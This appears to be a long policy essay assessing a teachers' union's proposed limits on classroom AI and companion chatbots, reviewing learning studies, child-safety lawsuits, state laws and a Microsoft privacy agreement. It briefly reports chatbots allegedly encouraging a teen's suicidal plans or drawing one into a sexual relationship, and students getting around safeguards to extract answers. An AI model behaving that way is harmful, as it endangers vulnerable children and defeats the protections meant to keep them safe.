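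The case for effort in learning comes from research on memory. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), describes "desirable difficulties", which are challenges that make students perform worse during practice but help them remember and apply more later. For example, trying to recall how to add fractions before looking up the method feels worse than rereading it and leads to more mistakes, but students remember more. Good practice scores and a student's own sense of how much she is learning can therefore be misleading.

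But not all effort is useful, so a tool's effect on learning depends on which effort it removes. Searching through a badly organized textbook doesn't teach a student fractions, and a tool that does the searching leaves the student more attention for the math.

### The union's argument about young children

Weingarten's speech and columns suggest roughly this argument, though she has not set it out step by step: students learn by working through difficulties, and chatbots let them skip the difficulties. Young children have not yet built the skills they would be handing over, so they should first build them without AI. An adult who asks a chatbot to draft a letter already knows how to write one and can judge the draft, but a seven-year-old does not yet have those skills.

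Many teachers seem to share the worry. In her June column, Weingarten wrote that the academy's most in-demand class is about cognitive offloading and critical thinking. It teaches teachers to encourage "productive struggle" instead of letting students outsource their thinking. Sari Beth Rosenberg, a New York history teacher, told Sparks she warns her students that they will never develop strong critical thinking if they rely on AI for it. But Rosenberg teaches high school, and the class's popularity is evidence of teachers' worries, not of AI's effect on children.

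There is good evidence that effort produces learning. Whether chatbots remove the useful kind of effort depends on the chatbot and how students use it, as the experiments below show.

The claim about young children is plausible, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. Beginners usually need more help than experienced learners. Worked examples, for instance, help novices but can hold back advanced students, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. A child who doesn't know how to start a problem learns little without a hint, and in a class of 25 the teacher may not reach her for ten minutes. The union's argument is stronger if young children are also worse at noticing when they have stopped thinking or when the chatbot is wrong. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, an analysis of AI in primary mathematics,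 describes this as likely because young children's awareness of their own thinking is still developing.

### The experiment in Turkish high schools

The best-known experiment on offloading is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It involved nearly a thousand students in three high school grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study. Some students practiced math with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the solutions. A third group worked from a textbook. Afterward, everyone took an exam without AI.

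Compared with the textbook group, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems but scored 17% lower on the exam, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reported. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the textbook group on the exam. Suppose that a typical student with a textbook solves 40 of 100 practice problems and later gets 60 points on the exam. The percentages would then give these results:

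| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 59 | 50 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 91 | 60 |

Practice scores rose while exam scores fell because the practice scores measured what students could do with the chatbot, and the exam scores measured what they could do alone. A student who asks the chatbot for the solution gets credit for the problem but misses the practice of attempting it. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The students did not realize that this had hurt their learning, and even high achievers were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

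The hint-giving version is evidence that chatbots don't always make students learn less, but it gives schools little reason to buy one. In the example, the student solved 51 more practice problems but learned no more from them. A school that looked only at the practice scores would greatly overestimate how much the chatbot helped students learn.

None of these students was under 11. The experiment is also partly out of date, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. A newer chatbot would make fewer mistakes, which should help students who read its explanations, but it would also give more reliable answers to students who only want to copy. So far there is little sign that better models alone produce more learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those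 that used ChatGPT-4.

### Asking for explanations or asking for answers

An ordinary chatbot can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On a test without AI immediately afterward, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations.

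The chat logs help explain this. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. In the first session, the essays from that 9% were much better than those of students without AI, by 1.5 standard deviations. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the advantage was gone. But the 9% was probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so they may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

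The fixed time limit also matters because students in this experiment could not use AI to finish early, as they can with homework. Contractor and Reyes do not claim that their result means widespread AI use will raise learning.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied how students work unsupervised, using ten years of data from the online math program ALEKS. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, employs four of the five researchers. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to work on the screen. In the years after ChatGPT's release, students' time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school.

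The difference in speed disappeared on supervised college placement tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster at word problems. Their odds of answering word problems correctly on those tests also fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The pattern is much the same as in Turkey, though these students were not in an experiment. The 25% estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%, and the researchers inferred AI use from the type of problem rather than observing it.

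Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied chatbot use in a university course on mathematical proofs. Once all students had access to the chatbot, each additional 100 messages a student sent was associated with a score about three points lower on the next exam. Students with less confidence in their abilities also sent more messages, so part of the gap may reflect which students asked for help rather than the effect of the help. The researchers still recommend against using chatbots as tutors and suggest building AI help into the exercises.

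Contractor and Reyes report that secondary students in China who used AI lost exam points mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments in which researchers steered learners toward asking for help rather than answers, for example by having the chatbot withhold solutions or requiring students to take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores, so telling students to use AI well may not be enough.

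### Trials in which AI tutoring worked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) and the Stanford review describe several trials in which students learned more with an AI tutor, or with a human tutor assisted by AI. Google's researchers ran two of the trials below, one in Britain with the math platform Eedi (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025) and one in Sierra Leone with the organization Fab AI (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026).

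| Trial | Students | How the AI was involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Grades 3 to 9, in 11 schools | Math tutor on WhatsApp, two school sessions a week | Gain of 0.36 standard deviations |
| Harvard | Undergraduates | Tutor built for their physics course | About twice the learning gain of a good active class |
| United States (Tutor CoPilot) | Students of 900 human tutors | Suggestions that only the tutor saw | 4 percentage points more students mastered a topic |
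| Britain | 165 students aged 13 to 15 | Draft messages that a human tutor checked | At least as good as human tutors alone |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students aged 13 or older | Shared tablets or computers in lessons that teachers planned | Gain of 0.26 standard deviations |

Adults played a large part in the last three. In Britain, human tutors approved 76% of the AI's messages with no more than trivial edits. That is a good rate for a drafting tool, but students would have read the rest too if tutors hadn't changed or rejected them. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each lesson, pairs of students worked with Google's Gemini, and the class then discussed the results. Students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of their conversations. Those who were already good at math gained the most, which is a concern if the purpose is to help students who are behind.

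Only the Ghanaian trial clearly included students young enough to be covered by the union's proposed ban. The American trial fits the union's policy well, because the students never used the AI and it helped the worst-rated tutors most. It made those tutors' students 9 percentage points more likely to master a topic.

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis revised every two months, is the most up-to-date overview for mathematics. The November version covers 37 studies and 6,061 people. On average, students whose lessons involved generative AI did 0.52 standard deviations better, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. The estimate was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction and 0.09 when it replaced the teacher, although just four studies tested replacement.

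The average probably overstates the effect a school should expect. In the 12 studies that randomly assigned individual students, the effect was 0.35. Only three of the 37 studies tested students again after a delay, and offloading could leave students with knowledge that soon fades. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a review across science, technology and math in which the effect was only 0.08 after correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successes, though they found little sign of that bias in their own set of studies.

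Readers have reason to be wary of such summaries. In April 2026, a journal retracted a 2025 meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning, one of the most cited on the subject, because of discrepancies in the analysis. In programming, where students have used AI heavily, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a small average effect of 0.14 that could easily be zero. Some of its studies let students use the AI during the test, so their results are very little help to a school trying to judge whether students are leaving their thinking to AI.

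### Khanmigo after two years

Khanmigo, the chatbot Weingarten watched in Newark, spread before anyone had tested it in a large trial. The number of school students using it rose from 40,000 to 700,000 in one year, according to K-12 Dive. This fits her complaint that technology in schools has been an experiment on children, although the first large trial found no harm.

Oreopoulos and Low ran that trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling students would practice on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other math software. Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

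The AI may not have caused even this small gain, which is about what researchers would expect from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without a chatbot. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Just 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reported that some students tried to talk the chatbot into giving them the answers.

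In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan emphasized a higher figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the researchers' estimate of the gain for a student who takes part actively for a full year. That is a fair estimate of what the whole program can do for students who stay in it, but it doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the practice. Khan has admitted that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students, and his organization has redesigned it to start automatically during practice. The redesign reached schools too late for the trial, so the trial's results may soon be out of date.

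The trial gives Weingarten limited support. Khanmigo withheld answers, as designed, and there is no sign that students who had it learned less. Most of them ignored it, which is disappointing but isn't cognitive offloading. A district could reasonably decide that Khanmigo is not worth the trouble, but it costs far less than intensive human tutoring. Khanmigo costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive tutoring can cost several thousand dollars per student and typically produces gains of about 0.3 standard deviations.

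These students were in grades 6 to 8, so the trial says nothing direct about the third-graders who use Khanmigo in Newark.

### What researchers know about children under 11

There is very little good evidence about children this young. By October 2025, the Stanford researchers had collected 818 papers on AI in education, and only 20 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Fourteen of those concerned students' own use of AI, with seven set in high schools, seven in universities and none in elementary schools.

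The first large American trials with elementary students since then ended up measuring, instead, how much students used the AI. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied 355 students in two districts, in grades 1 to 5 in one and grades 1 to 3 in the other. All of them had access to an AI reading program, and a randomly chosen group also had a human tutor to keep them engaged. In one district, the tutors were middle school students. Schools were supposed to provide at least two half-hour sessions a week, but among children without a tutor, nearly half never used the program, and average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

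The tutors raised use by one to four minutes a week, but reading scores did not improve. Because every child had access to the AI, these results do not show whether the program worked better than no program. Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

Several states have bought Amira, an AI tutor that listens to young children read aloud. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports a Utah evaluation in which children at risk of falling behind who used Amira did better than similar children. But only 249 of the 8,036 at-risk children used it for the recommended time, and they may have been unusually diligent or had unusually determined parents. Amira's chief executive says many independent teams have found that it works. Susanna Loeb, who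 runs a Stanford center on tutoring and worked on both the review and the trials with Robinson, still finds AI tutoring promising but says no solid research shows it can work at scale in the United States.

The union's ban would cover Amira, though the program also doesn't fit well with the union's argument that AI does students' thinking for them. Amira listens to a child read and corrects her. It might correct the wrong thing, as one mother in New Mexico complained to Jacobson, but the child still has to do the reading and thinking herself.

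The most favorable evidence comes from Strohmaier and colleagues. Twelve of their 37 studies involved children in primary school or younger, and the average effect for this group was 0.83 standard deviations, the highest for any age. But nine of the 37 studies involved AI used only by the teacher, for instance to prepare materials, which the union does not oppose. The figure for young children therefore does not isolate the effect of children using a chatbot themselves. Effects were also larger in groups and in lessons led by a teacher, which may be how many of the youngest children encountered AI.

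In the ALEKS data, fifth-graders, who are mostly 10 or 11, showed no detectable change in how long they spent on word problems after ChatGPT appeared. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that few of them were using chatbots to skip their math. The researchers attribute the result to younger students having less independent access to AI. If they are right, the result may not hold in schools that give these students chatbots.

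### Two ways to read the gap

Someone who favors caution would say that schools should not give young children a product without good evidence that it helps them. Older students using ordinary chatbots have sometimes learned less without noticing, and a second-grader is even less likely to notice. If AI slowed her progress in reading, the school might not find out for years. Students also seem to lose little by waiting, since the best American trial of an AI tutor found only a small gain, and teachers know other ways to teach fractions.

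An opponent of the ban would answer that a lack of evidence does not show that AI harms students. Schools use plenty of textbooks and worksheets that nobody has tested in a randomized trial. The few results for young children are mostly neutral or good, and a child whose school cannot afford a human tutor may have no other help when she is stuck. The ban is also untested, and it would make it hard for the research consortium in the same plan to collect the missing evidence.

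The cautious reading is more convincing for a school board deciding whether to buy a chatbot now. It does not justify a ban with no end date, but the union could fix this by allowing small trials and setting a date to review the results.

The union's age limits also don't match the evidence. The clearest signs that chatbots reduce learning come from high schools and colleges, yet the union would let high school students use AI under supervision. Its outright ban covers the ages researchers know least about. The union can reply that teenagers already have the basic skills and that supervision would stop the worst habits. But much of the offloading in the ALEKS data seems to have happened without supervision, and a 16-year-old who has the basic skills can still miss out on a year of algebra by offloading the work.

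A rule based on these studies would depend less on age and more on what the software does. It would keep programs that hand over finished answers away from students of any age who are still learning the skill. It would be more lenient toward programs that listen to a child read or that a teacher uses with the whole class. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban, because a principal can easily check whether third-graders have a chatbot but not whether it gives too much help. Bastani told the Stanford reviewers that students keep finding ways around developers' limits, so the school would have to keep checking.

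## Companion chatbots and human relationships

Weingarten also thinks children need more time with other people, so even a chatbot that never gave away an answer would not satisfy her. In her May speech, she called learning "a deeply human endeavor" and said that the relationship between student and teacher has one of the largest effects in education research. She described teachers wondering how a robot would build trust with students or know that someone was having a bad day.

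The union therefore argues that elementary schools should not give students AI to use, and that nobody should have a social companion chatbot until at least 16. In its July resolution, the AFT wrote that AI in elementary schools "risks replacing authentic human connection" with systems that cannot nurture empathy or trust. Part of the concern is that it could take up time children would otherwise spend with people. The union opposes companion chatbots because they imitate people, which might hurt even a child with plenty of friends.

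Whether a classroom chatbot takes time away from people depends on what it replaces. A third-grader who practices subtraction with a chatbot instead of a worksheet loses no human contact, but she does if she used to practice with a classmate. Software can also give teachers more time with students. In Newark, the teacher may have been able to lead a small group's science experiment because the other students were working with Khanmigo. The research on students' relationships with teachers is a good reason to protect that time, but it does not show that 20 minutes with a tutoring program is harmful.

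The psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) told senators that chatbots could erode adolescents' social skills and do not really mimic human relationships. He discussed two periods of special vulnerability, up to age 6 and from about 10 to 25. Many elementary students fall between the two, so his testimony fits the proposed companion ban better than the classroom ban.

### Where a companion begins

Testifying for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, Torney (2025) defined AI companions as chatbots whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, such as companionship, romance or mental health support. Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters, is a well-known example. A tutoring chatbot's purpose is to teach, while a general assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject. Weingarten's definition, programs that "simulate human relationships", is hard to apply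 to a general assistant because it does not mention purpose.

In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas said he used chatbots to practice for tests. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" Suppose a lonelier boy asks it such things every night and comes to think of it as his best friend. If the union's ban covers only products sold for companionship, it would not cover ChatGPT and would not help him. The Fulcrum published the same objection to companion bans in general. If the ban instead covers any program that can act like a friend, it would cover nearly every general chatbot and take ChatGPT away from a ninth-grade class working under a teacher's supervision, a use Weingarten's plan otherwise allows.

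In May 2026, the Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada directed its 50,000 members to keep AI that simulates friendship, counseling or intimate relationships out of schools, according to Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Phil McRae, the association's executive officer, admitted that it, too, still has to work out what counts as such AI.

A tutor with a personality is difficult in a different way. A math program for sixth-graders might appear as a cartoon owl that cheers when a student gets a fraction right. That owl is hardly a simulated friend, but it comes close to being one if it tells her that it missed her over the weekend and asks her to stay a little longer, even though the product is still a tutor.

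A program's behavior is a better basis for restricting it than its product category. The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement for AI suppliers from the union's National Academy for AI Instruction, bars them from giving school users features meant to foster emotional attachment, simulate friendship, draw out sensitive information or keep students engaged "for longer than the learning task requires". An owl character that cheers students on would be allowed, but one designed to make them emotionally attached to it would not. The standard covers only products designed mainly for education, so it would not protect a student using a personal ChatGPT account.

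### How many children use them, and for what

Surveys show fairly well how many children use chatbots, but not how many have a companion. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, which counted chatbots and companions together. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used either. Nearly half of teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time.

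The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, NPR reported. That category is wide enough to include both a student worried about a chemistry test and one who talks to a virtual girlfriend for three hours a day. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, has said that over half of teenagers regularly use companions, but it also counts "companion-like" products, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech's Reckless Release of AI Companion Products Sacrifices Safety for Profit* (2026).

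Strong attachment seems to be much less common. Of the teenagers who had used AI, 11% told Common Sense Media that they enjoyed it "a lot". Of all the young people surveyed, 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, whereas 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. A small group of children could still be very dependent on AI, and they would have the most to gain from a ban.

### Loneliness and dependence

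In the JED survey, students who turned to AI in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that AI might be contributing to the problem, or that students already in distress might be more likely to use it. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data suggest that unhappy children seek out AI, which may then make them feel worse.

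Experiments could help separate the two, but the best-known one studied adults. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the result doesn't show that heavy use was the cause.

Twenge, the psychologist who testified alongside Horvath, conceded that there is not yet much research on AI. But she said companion apps worry her even more than social media does, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*. Her worry is a fair reason for caution about a product that most children can easily do without, but it is not evidence of how common or serious the harm is.

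### Deaths and lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots drew him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship and that the company failed to protect him. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide whether the app caused his death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it encouraged his suicidal plans. Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes worked but that he easily got around them. An OpenAI executive reportedly admitted internally that the safeguards "did not work as intended". This is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but it is much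 harder to know whether he would have lived without the chatbot. Transformer cautioned that the full facts would not come out before a trial.

A girl in Colorado began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). That timing alone does not show that the chatbots were responsible. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

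Lawmakers do not need to wait for verdicts before requiring better safeguards, because a chatbot is a dangerous product if a suicidal child can easily get around its safety rules. But the union's proposed ban on products sold as companions would not have covered the chatbot Raine used, which was a general assistant.

### What companies and lawmakers did

OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. However, more than a third of 9-year-olds have used one of the most popular chatbots, even though these officially require users to be at least 13. McQue reported that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes.

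State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). California's governor signed a law in September that requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Virginia's legislature sent two bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study. In its *Supplementary Report* (2026), the commission recommends regulating design features instead of content and reviewing the effects of any law after it passes.

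New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, also regulates features rather than banning companions outright. From January 1, 2027, companies may not offer anyone under 18 a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features. These include messages that use flattery, encourage secrecy, or suggest that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, Levy reported. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

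The law applies to almost any generative AI program that holds a continuing conversation, so it probably protects the lonely boy better than the union's ban would. It may also apply to the owl, because it exempts purposes such as customer service but doesn't clearly exempt tutoring. Under a strict reading of the law, even an owl that says "I love fractions!" is claiming to have emotions. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

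In Congress, the bill closest to the union's proposal is the GUARD Act. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, it would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer them chatbots that solicit suicide or engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Fairplay, a child-safety group, praised the senators' efforts but wanted a stronger definition of companions so that the bill would cover more of the chatbots that harm children.

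The House passed a children's online safety package in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing bills, some covering chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

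The AFT does not appear to have publicly endorsed the GUARD Act or New York's law. Both would protect 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the union's ban might leave out. China went further in April 2026 by prohibiting services that simulate friendships, family ties or romances with minors, according to Brookings. Under Britain's standards for AI in schools, developers should not imply that a product has emotions or personhood.

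### Objections to a ban

To keep out a 15-year-old, a company has to check every user's age, including adults'. Users may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan, which the company could lose or misuse. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, New York's law reduces this risk by requiring companies to offer a method that needs no government ID and to delete the age data afterward. A cutoff at 16 may be harder to enforce than one at 18, because many 15- and 16-year-olds have no official document that shows their age. Ambrose, writing for a technology policy think tank, considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective and wants better parental controls and narrower safeguards against documented harms.

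Some isolated people also say that companions help them. When Stanford researchers surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They were adults who had chosen to use the app, and nobody knows how they would have done without it. Public Citizen, a strong critic of companions, calls the evidence on whether they relieve loneliness mixed. McRae worries that schools short of counselors will buy chatbots as a quick fix, and he would rather spend the money on human support. He is probably right about what schools should buy. But a ban would reach a lonely teenager sooner than a new counselor would, so whether the union's ban would help her depends a good deal on the mental health spending it also calls for.

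Most companion use also happens outside school, where a classroom rule has no effect. Teachers can still warn students, and the figures for 9-year-olds are a reason to start by fourth grade. The elementary ban need not prevent this, because a teacher can explain that a chatbot is not a friend without having the class use a chatbot.

### What this means for classroom tools

The evidence about companion chatbots gives little support for removing supervised tools from elementary schools. The deaths involved older children who confided in chatbots privately, often for months, which is very different from a third-grader reading aloud to Amira for ten minutes with her teacher in the room. The surveys mostly cover children's free time and do not show whether school use affected their friendships.

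The union's better argument is that classroom use may lead to private use. Raine's parents say he first used a chatbot for homework. A seven-year-old who uses a friendly chatbot at school may trust one more readily at home, and her parents may assume such products are safe because the school chose one. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is true, supervising children in class would not be enough, because the harm would happen later, outside the classroom.

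Even then, a school could deal with much of the risk by choosing tools that are limited to the lesson and do not simulate feelings. The academy already asks this of its suppliers in its standard. AI could still take up time children would spend with other people, but that is a reason to limit how long they use it, and the concern applies equally to a worksheet a child does alone.

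## Safety and privacy rules for AI in schools

Chatbots collect what children type into them, so schools have to decide whether to trust the companies that hold the data. Weingarten's May plan would bar companies from serving schools unless they met a "gold standard" of safety and privacy. She said districts had been buying AI for children for several years. Sparks reported that she wanted the industry to lose the "overwhelming influence that basically stops legislatures" from protecting children.

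Schools have some enforceable privacy rules, although most predate generative AI. Her charge about industry influence applies more to Congress than to the states.

### What the law already covers

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 federal law, generally bars schools that take federal money from releasing a student's records without a parent's consent. One exception lets a school share records with a company that does work the school would otherwise do itself, if the school keeps direct control over the company's use of the records. Much classroom software depends on this exception. But FERPA mostly regulates schools, not companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that parents cannot sue under it, and the government's main penalty is to cut off a school's federal money, which it never did in the law's first 50 years.

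The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data online from a child under 13, though a school can often consent on the parent's behalf. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* that COPPA is more than two decades older than generative AI and does not address how companies train their models. That is true of the law itself, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, partly filled the gap in 2025. It revised its rules and stated that a company needs separate parental consent before giving children's data to another company to train AI, though this protection does not cover teenagers.

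Many states go further. California bans companies from selling information about school students or using it for targeted advertising. In New York, where the academy is based, a 2014 law bars school contractors from selling students' personal information or using it for marketing, and state rules give contractors seven days to report a breach to the school. Much of the country therefore already had laws covering two promises the union later won from Microsoft, on selling data and on advertising.

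These laws are weaker on AI. California's lets a company use student information to improve its own product, which could arguably include training a model. Some newer state laws on AI in education regulate only schools. Ohio, for instance, required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but these policies do not bind the companies that sell to the districts.

The AFT was therefore exaggerating when it wrote in September that schools had no "meaningful federal and state rules" for AI, though its claim about training was close to the truth. In November Weingarten again said there was almost no federal or state regulation, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). New York's governor had signed the state's law on chatbot features 13 days earlier.

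### Attempts to stop the states

The industry and its allies in Washington have tried to prevent states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that part. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI. By September 2026 he and the industry were still pushing to block state rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

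Congress has not passed protections of its own, although the industry's 99-to-1 loss in a Senate vote shows that it does not control the legislature. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a broader duty of care toward minors, passed the Senate in 2024 but has stalled since senators reintroduced it, Gioino wrote. Lobbying is a likely reason, though the House and Senate also disagree about how strict such laws should be. States that want to set conditions on the AI their public schools buy have less excuse for waiting, because Trump's order specifically exempted such rules from the proposed federal law.

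### The negotiations

In May 2026 Weingarten said the companies had agreed in principle to the union's standards but were slow to sign because they would have to change their products. She also said the union would give up the companies' money if it could not get safety terms.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic was among the companies that had agreed. Chalkbeat named only Microsoft and OpenAI, while Weingarten's speech also included Anthropic. Chalkbeat probably left Anthropic out, since the same article also omitted it when describing the academy as a partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft, although Anthropic had helped fund the academy from the beginning. Later statements also fit the speech. In July, Anthropic said it was working with the union to "align our terms and privacy practices" with the standard (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). When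 Anthropic signed in November, the AFT said the company had already committed to the principles.

The union's threat to give up the companies' money is hard to assess. Following through would hurt the union far more than the companies, because the academy depends on that money. But the companies probably value the union's approval, so they had a reason to take the threat seriously. The union does not appear to have set a public deadline. By mid-November OpenAI had apparently still not signed, and there is no sign that the union had given up the company's $10 million.

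### What Microsoft agreed to

Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the agreement on September 7, 2026, which was Labor Day, and announced it two days later. The parties are Microsoft and the academy, and there are blank signature lines for other companies. These are the main duties in the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction agreed with Microsoft:

| Subject | What Microsoft must do | Main limit |
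|---|---|---|
| Training | Keep students' and educators' data out of AI training | It may use some data for safety tools, such as those that detect self-harm or grooming |
| Collection | Collect only what the product needs | A district can approve tracking or biometrics in writing |
| Ownership | Never sell data or use it for advertising, and let districts export and delete it | Deletion can take 180 days |
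| Human control | Let people review AI decisions, and let districts turn products off by age or grade | The district chooses the settings |
| Audits | Obtain security and privacy certificates from outside auditors, and have outsiders test its defenses every year | One certificate, for managing AI, may not come until the end of 2027 |
| Breaches | Tell the district within 72 hours of learning of a breach or reasonably suspecting one | The first notice can be incomplete |
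| Families | Offer plain-language guides within 90 days | Families cannot enforce this |
| Fairness | Pay for an independent study of how well its products serve different students | Only the academy and the AFT can enforce this |
| New features | Give notice of major changes and let districts turn them off | The district has to act |

The ban on training is the strongest of these. It covers prompts, uploaded files and anything Microsoft derives from them, including data without names. It also applies to data Microsoft collected before signing, and it never expires. Under the safety exception, Microsoft must use as little data as it can and show that each use qualifies. If the academy asks, a senior Microsoft officer must confirm in writing every year that the company has obeyed the ban. A teacher who uploads her lesson plans and her students' essays would therefore know much more clearly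 where they might end up than she would with most companies.

Microsoft may still use "telemetry", technical data about how people use a product, to improve that product, once it has removed anything that could reasonably identify a person. Sparks warned that AI can often identify people from supposedly anonymous data. In her example, an AI tool connects a student's essay about a family fight in Maine with a teacher's request for help writing to a child whose parents are divorcing. Microsoft could not treat essays or chatbot requests as telemetry under this agreement, because they are not technical data, though the risk she describes is real for AI in general. The telemetry exception matters more for records such as student login times, which might identify someone in a very small class.

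The AFT overstated the limits on tracking when it said in its press release that "students can never be tracked". The ban on keystroke logging, face recognition and similar practices has an exception for anything the district approves in writing. Microsoft also won an exemption for two tools that coach students in public speaking, which is reasonable because those tools have to analyze a student's voice to work.

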